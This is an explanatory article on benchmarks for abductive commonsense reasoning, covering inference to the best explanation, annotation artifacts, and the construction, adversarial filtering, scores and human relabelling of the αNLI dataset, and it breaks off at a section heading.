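# Benchmarks for abductive commonsense reasoning: αNLI, Sen-Making, δ-NLI and WinoWhy as tests of inference to the best explanation

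## What inference to the best explanation is and what a test of it needs

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Someone walks into the kitchen in the morning, finds a dirty plate, breadcrumbs, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton, and concludes that a housemate got up for a midnight snack. The scene doesn't prove this, since a burglar might have eaten there or the housemate might have staged the scene as a prank. But the snack is the less contrived explanation, and most people would accept it without noticing that they had reasoned. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), which distinguishes abduction from deduction, where true premises guarantee the conclusion, and from induction, which appeals only to observed frequencies.

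Researchers use four English-language datasets from 2019 and 2020 to test whether language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) can infer the best explanation, or do something close to it. In αNLI, the model must choose which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. In Sen-Making, it must identify which of two statements is absurd, and why. In δ-NLI, it must judge whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and in WinoWhy, it must identify why a pronoun refers to what it does. Only the αNLI paper presents its dataset as a test of abduction. Whether the other three also test abduction depends on what the word means, and philosophers have used it for two different things.

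### Finding a hypothesis and choosing one

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who coined the term "abduction", gave it this schema: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be "a matter of course"; so there is reason to suspect A. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, illustrates it with combustion. A burning object goes out in a vacuum. This is expected if burning consists in combining with oxygen, as Lavoisier held. The older phlogiston theory also predicts this, because it holds that burning releases a substance into the surrounding air, and a vacuum has no air to receive it. The schema gives reason to suspect both theories, though they contradict each other, and has no step for choosing between them.

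On the usual reading, Peirce did not want such a step. He placed abduction at the stage of inquiry where people come up with hypotheses and left the testing to deduction and induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that the schema does not fit even that stage, because someone must already have thought of A before it can appear in the second premise. It also notes that Peirce's writings on abduction never mention a *best* explanation.

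Inference to the best explanation means accepting the hypothesis that explains the observations better than its rivals do. Gilbert Harman named the idea in a short 1965 paper. He argued that a hypothesis must be compared with its rivals because several hypotheses will usually explain the same evidence, and nobody is warranted in accepting one before being able to reject the rest. He briefly listed what might make one hypothesis better than another (it is simpler, more plausible, explains more or is less ad hoc) but said he would not take the problem further. Philosophers have worked on these criteria ever since without agreeing on what they mean.

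Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, distinguish hypothesis generation from hypothesis selection and classify αNLI as selection. Any multiple-choice test must also be a test of selection, because it supplies the candidate hypotheses. Choosing well among them doesn't show whether a model could have generated them.

"Best" is ambiguous. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, distinguishes the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely correct but gives almost no understanding. Lipton thought the theory should be about loveliness, because saying that scientists infer the likeliest hypothesis is about as uninformative as saying that great chefs prepare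 the tastiest meals. He claimed that people use loveliness as their guide to likeliness, preferring explanations that cover more phenomena, describe a mechanism or simplify the overall picture, because they take these features as signs of truth.

Benchmarks mostly score likeliness. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), which introduced αNLI, defines the task as selecting the hypothesis that is most probable given the observations. A model might do this by comparing how well each hypothesis explains the events, or by estimating probability in some other way, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. Items on which the likeliest and loveliest candidates differ would help, but they are awkward to write because the two candidates can be compatible. Lipton notes that a scientist can accept both the empty explanation that opium has a "dormitive power"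 and a chemical one, so a two-option item would force an unnecessary choice.

### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen raised the best-known objection to inference to the best explanation. People can compare only the hypotheses they have thought of, and the winner, he writes in *Laws and Symmetry*, "may well be the best of a bad lot". Believing a hypothesis means taking it to be more likely true than false. Beating the other candidates does not establish that without a prior belief that the truth is probably on the list, and even that belief may not be enough. A racegoer may think that one of six horses will probably win and that horse No. 1 is the best of the six, yet still put No. 1's chance of winning well under one half.

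Lipton replies to this objection by adding a threshold, so that one accepts the best available explanation only if it is also good enough. Theo Kuipers weakens the conclusion, inferring only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals, not that it is true. One could also add "none of the above" to the list, which guarantees that the truth is on it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this hypothesis predicts nothing definite and so will rank badly as an explanation. Davey argues in *There Are No Bad Lots* that the objection defeats only poorly formulated versions of the inference.

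This dispute matters for benchmarks because a multiple-choice item forces a choice, and van Fraassen remarks that forced choices reveal very little about belief. If a princess must open one of N doors, with tigers behind all but one, her choice shows only that she gave that door at least a 1/N chance of being safe. Similarly, a model that picks candidate A over candidate B has ranked A above B, but it may rate both as poor. A high score can therefore support Kuipers's comparative conclusion, but to support a stronger one, the test would need to let the model reject every candidate.

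### Wet grass, with numbers

At seven in the morning the lawn is wet. Three hypotheses would explain this: it rained in the night, the sprinkler came on, or a passing elephant sprayed the grass with its trunk. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis h once the outcome O is known:

P(h|O) ∝ P(O|h) P(h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone looked at the lawn. P(O|h) is the likelihood, the probability of a wet lawn if the hypothesis is true. The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes that exactly one of the three hypotheses is true.

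| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 75% |
| Sprinkler | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 25% |
| Elephant | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.0000009 | 0.00025% |

The hypotheses all fit the observation equally well, so the likelihood is the same in every row and cancels. Rain is therefore three times as probable as the sprinkler both before and after the observation. General knowledge about where elephants live rules out the elephant.

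The example also separates three grades of wrong candidate. The lowest grade contradicts the facts. "The grass stayed dry until eight" gives the observation a likelihood of zero, so this candidate fails however high its prior. A candidate is consistent if it can be true together with everything else stated, and plausible if it is likely enough that people would accept it. The elephant belongs to the middle grade, which is consistent but not plausible. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* collects some philosophers' examples of this grade, including Lipton's trained monkey on snowshoes, offered to explain some tracks, and Gerhard Schurz's cows in sandals, offered to explain footprints on a beach. The sprinkler belongs to the highest grade, which is plausible but worse than a rival.

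Harman (1988) gives an arithmetical example of the two lower grades. Some function F gives F(4) = 8 and F(9) = 18. The obvious hypothesis is F(X) = 2X. The rival F(X) = 3X contradicts the data because it gives F(4) = 12. But F(X) = 2X + (X−1)(X−3)(X−4)(X−9) fits both data points, because the added product is zero at 4 and at 9. For X = 2 it predicts −10, where the simple rule predicts 4. Infinitely many such formulas fit the data, so consistency alone cannot exclude them.

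The grades matter because they require different abilities. A check for contradictions rules out the dry grass. Ruling out the elephant takes some knowledge of the world, but a person can do it without considering rain. Only the sprinkler has to be compared with a rival explanation, and Harman's inference consists of such comparisons. Some evidence suggests that checking consistency helps a model little once the candidates are reasonable. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) had models of that time write an explanation for each of two competing answers. A program then checked whether a formal proof linked the premise to the conclusion, which is a stricter test than consistency as defined above. Choosing by this check alone found the right answer 51% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, as the models could also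 write a logically tidy defence of the worse answer.

A second observation can change the ranking. Say the road beside the lawn is dry, and rain would leave it dry only one time in a hundred, while the sprinkler and the elephant never wet the road. The likelihood for rain falls to 0.009 and its product to 0.0027. The sprinkler's product stays at 0.09, which is now about 97% of the total. The elephant is roughly four times more probable than before but still very unlikely. The evidence now determines the ranking, as the prior did before, so an item built this way would test whether a model uses all of the facts.

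### Why it happened, and why one should believe it

A "why" question can seek an explanation or reasons for belief, and the two are easy to confuse. Hempel draws this distinction in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*. Someone who asks "Why do the planets move in elliptical orbits?" already accepts that they do and wants to know what accounts for it. But if someone announces that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic, a listener who asks "Why should this be so?" wants grounds to believe the forecast before accepting it.

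Hempel held that a good explanation of a fact always gives a possible reason to believe it. But a reason to believe a fact doesn't always explain it. For example, a neighbour's report that the lawn is wet is an excellent reason to believe that it is wet, but it doesn't explain how the water got there.

In abduction, explanation and evidential support run in opposite directions. The rain explains the wet grass, and the wet grass is a reason to believe in the rain. In Lipton's example, a star's movement away from the earth explains why its light is shifted towards red, and the shift is an essential part of the astronomer's evidence for the movement. A test can therefore give a model a hypothesis and some evidence for it without requiring an explanation of anything.

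Sen-Making and WinoWhy both use Hempel's second kind of question. In Sen-Making, the question is why a statement should count as absurd, and in WinoWhy, it is why a reader should take a pronoun to mean one person or thing rather than another. An answer may also be an explanation, but showing that requires examining each dataset's items.

### The parts of an item, and how an item gives away its answer

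A multiple-choice item usually has a context, which sets the scene, and an outcome to be explained. The candidates are the options, which may be explanations, reasons or pieces of evidence. A label records which candidate counts as right, and a candidate labelled wrong is called a distractor. In an easy item about the lawn, the context is that Lena goes to bed on a cloudy evening, the outcome is that her lawn is wet at seven, and the candidates are overnight rain and a passing elephant. A model can get this right just by rejecting the implausible candidate. If the distractor is the sprinkler instead, the model has to compare two plausible explanations, but the label is open to dispute because the sprinkler really was the cause in one case out of four. Item writers therefore have to trade difficulty against agreement on the labels.

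A cruder way to get items right without reasoning is to use an annotation artifact, a pattern in the wording that gives away the label. Dataset builders often pay online workers to write the candidates, and people who write many sentences to order fall into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied the effects of those habits on SNLI, a large dataset in which a model must classify a hypothesis as following from a premise, contradicting it or doing neither. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, and the contradicting hypothesis reads "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Inserting "not" is a quick way to contradict something, so negation came to mark contradictions throughout the data.

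To measure how well the hypotheses alone predict the labels, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on them without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The score of a model that sees only part of each item is called a partial-input baseline. Gururangan and colleagues then retested three strong systems of the day on the items this classifier got wrong, and the best system's accuracy fell from 86.5% on the full test to 72.7%. Deleting the easy items doesn't fully solve the problem because it can create new clues to the labels. For example, if one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears only with the other two labels.

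An inference from one text to another should depend on both texts. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) gives this as the reason for the hypothesis-only check, which it applies to ten datasets. The equivalent for multiple-choice questions is to show a model the options without the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) does this with prompted language models and treats a score well above the score from always choosing the most common answer as a sign that artifacts may be affecting the results.

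A model can score well on partial input without relying on shallow cues. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of 12 models that saw only the options, and found them recalling facts and eliminating choices as well as exploiting shallow cues. In the lawn example, a model that reads only "it rained" and "an elephant sprayed the grass" will choose rain, and it will be right because rain has the higher prior. In αNLI's own probabilistic scheme, the baseline that sees only the hypotheses is a model of the prior. So a high partial-input score can mean careless writing or implausible distractors. In either case the model did not need the outcome to answer, so its success is poor evidence that it explained the outcome.

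### Four questions for a dataset

1. Is there an outcome to explain? The item has to present something as having happened or as being the case. A claim whose truth is still in doubt calls for evidence instead.

2. Are the candidates explanations of it? Each should be something that would account for the outcome if it were true. The neighbour's report about the lawn does not qualify.

3. Are the distractors at least consistent? If they contradict the item, a model can score well by spotting contradictions. This is a low bar, and the elephant clears it.

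4. Who decided which candidate is better? The label may come from a worker who had instructions to write a bad answer, from a vote among people who compared the candidates, or from the researchers themselves. A worker who wrote a sentence to be wrong has not necessarily compared it with anything.

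## αNLI: choosing what happened between two observations

Bhagavatula and colleagues introduce αNLI (pronounced "alpha-NLI" and short for abductive natural language inference) with a story about Jenny, who cleans her house and leaves for work with a window open just a crack. When she comes home, the house is a mess. They offer three hypotheses about what happened. A thief may have come in through the window. A large bird may have flown in and made the mess while trying to get out. Or Jenny may have opened a window at work, where the wind blew her papers everywhere. The third hypothesis fails because it explains a mess at work, not at home. The bird would account for the mess, but a large bird is unlikely to get through a crack, so the thief is the better explanation.

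An αNLI item has the same structure, with one hypothesis fewer:

- O1 is an observation.
- O2 is an observation from a later time.
- h+ is a plausible hypothesis that explains the two observations.
- h− is a hypothesis that is implausible, or merely less plausible than h+.

The model reads both observations and both hypotheses and has to pick h+. Guessing gets half the items right. In the terms used so far, O2 is the outcome and O1 is the context, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had to explain why O2 would follow O1. Bhagavatula and colleagues call the limit of two hypotheses a simplifying assumption, since any real situation has a massive number of them.

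### How workers wrote the dataset

The items come from a dataset named ART (Abductive Reasoning in narrative Text). Its observations are the first and last sentences of stories from ROCStories, a collection of about 50,000 five-sentence stories that Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) presented in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*. The stories describe everyday life and contain many causal links between events. Their topics vary widely because the writers could choose any subject, as *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017) notes. Mostafazadeh and colleagues had used the stories to test prediction: a system read the first four sentences and chose the right ending. In ART, the system is given the first sentence and the ending, and must infer what happened between them.

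Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses in two jobs. In the first, five workers per story read O1 and O2 and answered "What happened in-between?" in fewer than ten words. They had to write as simply as if they were talking to a child, leave out unnecessary details, and use names instead of pronouns where possible. Their answers became the plausible hypotheses.

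In the second job, three workers took each plausible sentence, confirmed that it made a plausible story, and then edited it so that the story became unlikely, implausible or inconsistent. They could change at most five words according to the paper's main text, or four according to its appendix. They also had to stay on topic. In a story about doctors, for example, they could mention health or a diagnosis but not aliens. This rule excludes the most absurd distractors.

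Kadiķis, Srivastav and Klinger (2022), in *Embarrassingly Simple Performance Prediction for Abductive Natural Language Inference*, quote a typical item. It is lunchtime and Kat is hungry (O1). Later, Kat and her coworkers enjoy a nice lunch outside (O2). The right answer is that Kat went to get a salad, and the distractor is that she decided to take a nap instead of eating. The salad fits the gap, but it barely explains why Kat ate with her coworkers or why outside. The instructions were to write a sentence that explains O2, but the question on the page was only what happened in between, which an ordinary next step in the story naturally answers. So most candidates are loose explanations, and some are closer to descriptions of an event between O1 and O2.

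| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of observations | 17,801 | 1,532 | 3,059 |
| Plausible hypotheses | 72,046 | 1,532 | 3,059 |
| Implausible hypotheses | 166,820 | 1,532 | 3,059 |

The training set keeps every sentence the workers wrote, about four plausible and nine implausible for each pair of observations. Researchers fine-tune models on 169,654 items made from these sentences, so the same observations appear many times with different hypotheses. Kadiķis and colleagues note that in some training items both hypotheses are plausible, but one is more so. The development and test sets have one item for each pair of observations, and an algorithm chose its two hypotheses.

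### Filtering out what BERT could solve

The algorithm is a form of adversarial filtering, which uses a model (the adversary) to find candidates that the model often gets wrong. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *SWAG*, a dataset about what happens next in a video. A language model produced 1,023 false endings for each caption, and the filter kept replacing those that a set of simple classifiers could tell from the true one. Bhagavatula and colleagues instead had people write the distractors, let the filter choose among several right answers as well as several wrong ones, and made the adversary BERT, a much stronger language model that Google released in 2018.

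The filter starts with one h+ and one h− for each pair of observations and then runs for 50 rounds. Each round has these steps:

1. Split the items at random into two parts.
2. Fine-tune BERT on the first part.
3. Have BERT score both hypotheses of every item in the second part, and subtract the score of h− from the score of h+. Call the difference δ. If δ is positive, BERT prefers the right answer.
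4. If δ is negative, leave the item alone, since BERT already gets it wrong.
5. If δ is positive, then with probability t replace the two hypotheses with another h+ and h− for the same observations that have a smaller δ.
6. Put the two parts back together.

Suppose BERT gives Kat's salad a score of 0.9 and her nap 0.2, so δ is 0.7. Other workers also wrote sentences about Kat's lunch. If a plausible one scores 0.6 and an implausible one 0.5, their δ is only 0.1, and this harder pair can replace the first.

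The probability t, which the paper calls a temperature, changes from round to round:

t = 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + e^(0.3(i − 37.5)))

Here i counts the rounds from 0 to 49. For the first half of the run t is close to 1, so the filter targets nearly every item that BERT gets right. By the 38th round t has dropped to about 0.6, and by the last it is 0.22, which lets the dataset stabilize.

BERT scored 88% before any filtering and about 69% afterwards. The filter can't separate annotation artifacts from reasoning, so the 19 points BERT lost may not all have come from artifacts. Zellers and colleagues deliberately gave their classifiers only stylistic features, such as length and word choice. They left alone cues in the meaning, such as how unlikely it is in any context to ride a horse using a hose. In ART's filter, BERT's input included the hypothesis and both observations. The filter was therefore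 as likely to replace an item that BERT solved by sound reasoning about Jenny's window as one it solved through an artifact.

A model's score also depends on whether it served as the adversary. Bhagavatula and colleagues built a second version of the dataset with OpenAI's first GPT model as the adversary. GPT, which had scored 80% before filtering, fell to 52.6% on that version, while BERT scored 72.0%. On ART itself, with BERT as the adversary, GPT scored 63.1%. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found the same effect when they ran a related filter on four other datasets with 18 different adversaries. Filtering made the tests harder for nearly all the models, but a model usually fell several places in the ranking when the adversary came from the same pretrained model. BERT's low score on ART is therefore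 partly a product of how the test was made, and is weaker evidence about abduction than the size of the drop suggests.

The filter affects the labels too. On the two datasets where Phang and colleagues could check, stronger adversaries left more items on which human annotators disagreed. They did not test αNLI, but the same thing could easily happen there. Some workers trying to write an implausible sentence will have written a plausible one by mistake. BERT will tend to score such a sentence highly, and the filter favors high-scoring sentences among those labeled wrong. Zellers and colleagues had people check the endings after filtering, and *HellaSwag* (2019), the successor to SWAG, describes the purpose of this check as removing adversarial endings that seem realistic. In ART, workers vetted the plausible sentences before filtering, and the filter made the final choice.

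It could also pair sentences that no worker had compared. The person who wrote a distractor had one particular h+ in view and made the story worse than that. The filter was free to set the distractor against a different h+ by somebody else. Three development items that Bhagavatula and colleagues print show that this happened, because the two hypotheses differ by far more than five words:

| O1 | O2 | h+ | h− |
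|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie goes to the mall for a purse to match her new dress. | She takes it to the counter, pays and goes home happy. | She found one that was perfect. | She found a beautiful dress after hours of looking. |
| It is a very hot summer day. | He feels much better. | He drank a glass of ice-cold water. | He decided to run in the heat. |
| Chad loves Barry Bonds, the baseball player. | He makes sure to take a picture to remember the event. | He waited after a game and met Barry. | He got to meet Barry online, chatting. |

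BERT got two of these three wrong. Most people would agree with all three labels, but Leslie's dress and Chad's online chat both make passable stories. The labels reflect what each writer intended. The human baseline later provided evidence that people agree with them when comparing the two candidates.

Finally, the training set was not filtered. A model that learns the workers' habits from it will rely on them in the test set, where the filter has removed those that BERT could use. This mismatch may account for some of the fall from 88%.

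### Bayes' rule with two observations

The wet lawn had one observation and a prior for each hypothesis. αNLI has an earlier observation as well, and the mathematics shows what it contributes. By the chain rule, the probability that O1, h and O2 all occur is

P(O1, h, O2) = P(O1) P(h|O1) P(O2|h, O1)

Dividing by P(O1, O2), which equals P(O1) P(O2|O1), gives the probability of the hypothesis once both observations are known:

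P(h|O1, O2) = P(O2|h, O1) P(h|O1) / P(O2|O1)

The denominator doesn't mention h. It is the same for both hypotheses, so it cannot affect which one wins:

P(h|O1, O2) ∝ P(O2|h, O1) P(h|O1)

P(h|O1), the probability of the hypothesis given how the story begins, replaces the prior. This probability is low for the bird at Jenny's window. P(O2|h, O1) is the likelihood of the ending. It also depends on O1 because the beginning of a story can change what an event in the middle leads to.

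Bhagavatula and colleagues also tested a simplified model, the linear chain, which drops that second appearance. It assumes that once h is known, O1 carries no further information about O2:

P(h|O1, O2) ∝ P(O2|h) P(h|O1)

The chain measures how likely h is to follow O1 and, separately, how likely O2 is to result from h. This is often enough, but the paper gives a story where it isn't. Carl goes to the store, desperate to find flour tortillas for a recipe, and leaves very frustrated. The two possible explanations are that the cashier was rude and that the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones.

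Suppose that each event has a 5% chance of happening on Carl's trip, that a rude cashier leaves 30% of shoppers very frustrated, and that this percentage is the same for people who want tortillas. A store with only corn tortillas would frustrate perhaps 2% of shoppers in general, as few of them came for tortillas at all. It would frustrate 80% of shoppers who were desperate for the flour kind. (All these numbers are invented.)

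| Hypothesis | P(h given O1) | Linear chain: P(O2 given h) | Product | Full model: P(O2 given h and O1) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude cashier | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Only corn tortillas | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.040 |

Under the linear chain, the rude cashier is fifteen times as likely as the corn tortillas. Under the full model, the corn tortillas have a probability of about 73%. The hypotheses are the same in both calculations, but the full model uses what Carl wanted to estimate how he would react, while the chain drops that information before this step.

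This is close to what Harman's inference requires, since a hypothesis has to explain *these* facts together. Success on such an αNLI item would be good evidence that a model had combined information from the whole story. However, the trained version of the chain is less likely to choose wrongly than the table suggests. It learns two scores, one for O1 with h and one for h with O2, and adds them. The first score need not be a true probability. It could reward a hypothesis for mentioning tortillas when O1 also mentions them, and the chain would then get Carl's story right without accounting for why he was frustrated.

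### The scores in 2019

Bhagavatula and colleagues fine-tuned BERT several times, each time restricting its input. These partial-input baselines correspond to different assumptions in the probability model. Each score for BERT and GPT is the average of five training runs.

| Solver | ART (BERT as adversary) | Version with GPT as adversary |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, hypotheses only | 59.5% | 55.9% |
| BERT, hypotheses and O1 | 63.5% | 63.9% |
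| BERT, hypotheses and O2 | 66.6% | 68.1% |
| BERT, linear chain | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| BERT, full input | 68.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT, full input | 63.1% | 52.6% |
| People | 91.4% | not given |

A simple classifier that used word length, word overlap and sentiment scored 50.6%, no better than chance, so the crudest artifacts are absent. A system that reached nearly 89% on SNLI, an ordinary entailment task, scored only 58.8% on αNLI after retraining on ART.

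BERT's full-input score is harder to interpret. With the hypotheses alone, BERT scored 9.5 points above chance, either by exploiting artifacts or because it had learned which events are rare. Adding O2 raised the score to 66.6%, and adding O1 as well raised it by only two more points. On this evidence, BERT made little use of the beginning of the story when it also had the end.

The right-hand column complicates that conclusion. With GPT as the adversary, BERT gained 3.9 points from the extra observation, and the full model beat the linear chain by 6.7. On ART, the full model and the linear chain are level. BERT with full input was ART's adversary, so the filter selected for items on which combining the two observations did not help BERT. Such a filter should produce a small gap between full and partial input, whatever BERT could do with an ordinary sample of stories.

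Bhagavatula and colleagues also sorted 1,000 test items by keywords. BERT did worst where the hypotheses involved numbers (56.8%, against 88.6% for people), though that score is rough because only 44 items involved numbers. It did best where the hypotheses involved emotions (72.6%, against 86.9%), which the researchers attribute to strong verbal cues about feelings.

The human score is a majority vote of three workers per item according to the paper's main text, but seven according to its appendix. The difference could affect the score. If each worker were independently right 80% of the time, a majority of three would be right on 90% of items and a majority of seven on 97%. Whichever number is correct, the majority did not choose the labelled answer on about one item in twelve.

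Unlike the models, people could also answer "None of the above" when neither hypothesis seemed plausible, so they did not have to choose the best of what van Fraassen calls a bad lot. Picking h+ therefore meant accepting it as plausible, which makes their 91.4% accuracy better evidence for the labels than a forced choice would have been.

### Why the wrong answers are wrong

Whether a high score requires picking the better explanation depends mostly on the distractors. Bhagavatula and colleagues examined the distractors in 1,000 random test items. They showed workers each distractor between its two observations and had them mark which step of the story, if any, was broken. The step from O1 to h− was broken if the event was unlikely to follow from the beginning, and the step from h− to O2 was broken if the event was unlikely to lead to the end. If neither was broken, the distractor also made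 a coherent story.

| What is wrong with h− | Share of items | BERT, full input | BERT, linear chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to follow O1 | 32.5% | 73.6% | 71.6% |
| Unlikely to lead to O2 | 45.3% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Coherent, but less plausible than h+ | 22.2% | 62.5% | 58.5% |
| All 1,000 items | 100% | 69.1% | 68.2% |

Jenny's bird, which is too large for the crack in the window, belongs in the first row. The man who goes running in the heat belongs in the second, because a run is an odd way to feel better on a hot day. Chad's online meeting with Barry Bonds probably belongs in the third. Chad could have saved a picture of the chat, but a meeting at the ballpark is a more natural occasion for a photograph.

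Only the third row resembles the choice between the rain and the sprinkler. In the other rows, a reader can find the distractor's fault without looking at h+. The workers in this study found it that way, since their task was to judge the distractor in its story, not to compare it with the right answer.

It follows that a solver could go a long way without comparing explanations. Imagine one that notices every broken step and never finds one in a right answer. It rejects the distractor in the first two rows and gets all of those items right, which is 32.5 + 45.3 = 77.8% of the test. On the remaining 22.2% it sees nothing wrong with either candidate and tosses a coin, which earns another 11.1%. Its total is

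77.8% + 11.1% = 88.9%

That is 2.5 points below the human score. With a sample of 1,000 items, the estimate could be off by a point or so. The solver is also idealised, and a real one would miss some faults and flag others that don't exist. But αNLI accuracy above roughly 88.9% requires something beyond rejecting bad stories. Every 2019 model scored far below that level. Kadiķis and colleagues report that by 2022 the best entry on the public leaderboard had reached 91.18%.

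Scoring above that line doesn't require much more. A solver that catches every broken step needs to get only 61% of the items with coherent distractors right to match the human score of 91.4%, because (91.4 − 77.8) / 22.2 is about 0.61. BERT already scored 62.5% on those items in 2019. It may have done so without comparing explanations, since it scored 59.5% on the whole test when given only the hypotheses. Knowing which events are generally common would help with coherent distractors too.

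BERT had its highest error rate on items with coherent distractors, as Bhagavatula and colleagues stress, but most of its mistakes were on items with broken ones. It got 30.9% of the 1,000 items wrong. Multiplying each row's share of the items by its error rate shows that coherent distractors account for 8.3 percentage points of this and broken ones for 22.6. So in nearly three quarters of its mistakes, BERT failed to reject a story that workers had marked as broken. A later model could close most of the gap with people just by getting better at rejecting these stories.

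Comparing the two versions of BERT gives a little evidence of joint reasoning. On coherent distractors, the full model beat the linear chain by four points, which is in the direction we would expect from the example of Carl's tortillas. But there were only 222 such items, so the lead was about nine items, and the chain did slightly better in the row above.

This argument is limited in an important way because a "broken" step in the analysis is an unlikely one, not necessarily a contradiction. The workers who wrote the distractors were allowed to make the story inconsistent, and some will have done so, but the analysis does not count those cases separately. Kat's nap comes close to a contradiction, since she decides to sleep instead of eating and then enjoys lunch with her coworkers, but this is strange rather than impossible because she may have woken up hungry. A program that looked only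 for logical contradictions would accept both this story and the one about Jenny's bird, so it would score below 88.9%, perhaps far below. The solver that reaches 88.9% needs to know how large birds are and what people do on hot days.

Likelihood is also a matter of degree, which makes rejecting a candidate hard to separate from comparing the two. Bhagavatula and colleagues describe the bird as "plausible" and, in the same sentence, as "somewhat implausible" given O1. Whether a worker would mark that step as broken depends on how unlikely an event has to be before it counts. A solver with a fixed threshold judges each candidate alone. A solver that picks the story with the less unlikely steps is comparing the two, in much the same way as the linear chain. Accuracy cannot show which of these a model does, but the distractor analysis shows that judging each candidate alone would be enough for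 more than three quarters of the items.

The filter also affected these proportions. It selected distractors that BERT rated highly, which are more likely to be coherent than the average spoiled sentence. The share of items that require a real comparison is therefore probably lower in the unfiltered training set than the 22.2% in the test set.

### Writing the explanation instead of choosing it

ART supports a second task, αNLG (abductive natural language generation), in which a model reads O1 and O2 and writes the hypothesis itself. This is nearer to what Peirce meant by abduction, because the model isn't given candidates to choose from. Bhagavatula and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and tried supplementing it with COMeT, a model that generates commonsense inferences about an event, such as what a person intended or would want next. The best combination scored 45% in a 2019 human evaluation,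 compared with 42% for GPT-2 without COMeT and 96% for human-written hypotheses.

The gap to human performance was about twice as wide as on αNLI, but the task is much harder to mark. In one item from the dataset's Hugging Face page, Stephen is at a party and later checks something and finds it completely broken. The reference answer is that he knocked over a vase while drunk. A dropped phone would explain the ending at least as well but share hardly any words with the reference. Even the human-written hypotheses scored only 8.25 on BLEU, an automatic measure that counts shared word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100, so reliable scoring depends on people reading the answers.

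## What later studies found about αNLI

On about one in twelve αNLI test items, most of the people who tried the item disagreed with its label. Each item had too few votes to show whether the label was mistaken or people disagreed about the story. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new judgments for each of the 1,532 items in αNLI's development set. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, also covers parts of two other benchmarks, but only items that had already divided annotators. Because it includes αNLI's full development set, its αNLI results describe the benchmark and not just its hard cases.

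### A hundred votes per item

Workers read both observations and chose the hypothesis more likely to lead from the beginning to the ending. They had no "none of the above" option and were instructed to pick the better hypothesis if unsure. About one item in ten was a hidden check with a nearly unanimous answer. The researchers blocked workers who got fewer than 75% of the checks right or missed four in a row, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the large splits among workers.

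Votes on most αNLI items are either close to unanimous or close to evenly split, so their distribution is roughly U-shaped. Nie and colleagues give the full distribution only as a histogram of entropy, a measure of disagreement that runs from 0 bits for a unanimous vote to 1 bit for a 50:50 vote. Their other figures imply an average of about 0.41 bits, the entropy of a 92:8 vote. Few items are near that average, because it combines the nearly unanimous items with the nearly even ones.

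The new majority contradicted the old label on 10.64% of the items, or 163 of them. Two examples:

| O1 | O2 | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Old label | New votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadie is on a huge hike. | Luckily she pushes herself and reaches the peak. | She almost gave up midway. | She wanted to go to the top. | 2 | 58 to 42 |
| Uncle Jock can't believe he is rich. | He lives well for a year, then is poor again. | He spent his money on extravagant things. | He managed his finances poorly. | 1 | 48 to 52 |

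A vote of 52 to 48 could easily go the other way with another hundred people. But most of the overturned labels are probably not near-ties. A separate group of workers voted on 200 of the αNLI items, and their majority matched the first group's on 97%. Two crowds should disagree on about half of all true ties, so a 3% disagreement suggests that ties make up roughly 6% of the items. Luck would then account for about three of the 10.64 points. On the other 7 or 8% of items, people consistently prefer the candidate that the dataset marks as wrong. (These are rough estimates, since 3% of 200 is only six items.)

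Nie and colleagues also fine-tuned nine models on αNLI's training set and grouped the items by how much people agreed. The models' accuracy fell from around 90% where agreement was highest to around 50% where it was lowest. RoBERTa-large, an improved version of BERT, matched 85.3% of the old labels and 83.7% of the new majority labels.

The models were also far too confident. The researchers compared each model's probabilities with the human votes using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. On Sadie's hike, a model that assigns 99% to the first hypothesis has a divergence of 1.26, while one that assigns 50% to each has a divergence of 0.01. Assigning 50% every time would have given an average divergence of 0.41 on αNLI, compared with 0.83 for the best of the nine models.

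### When neither candidate is best

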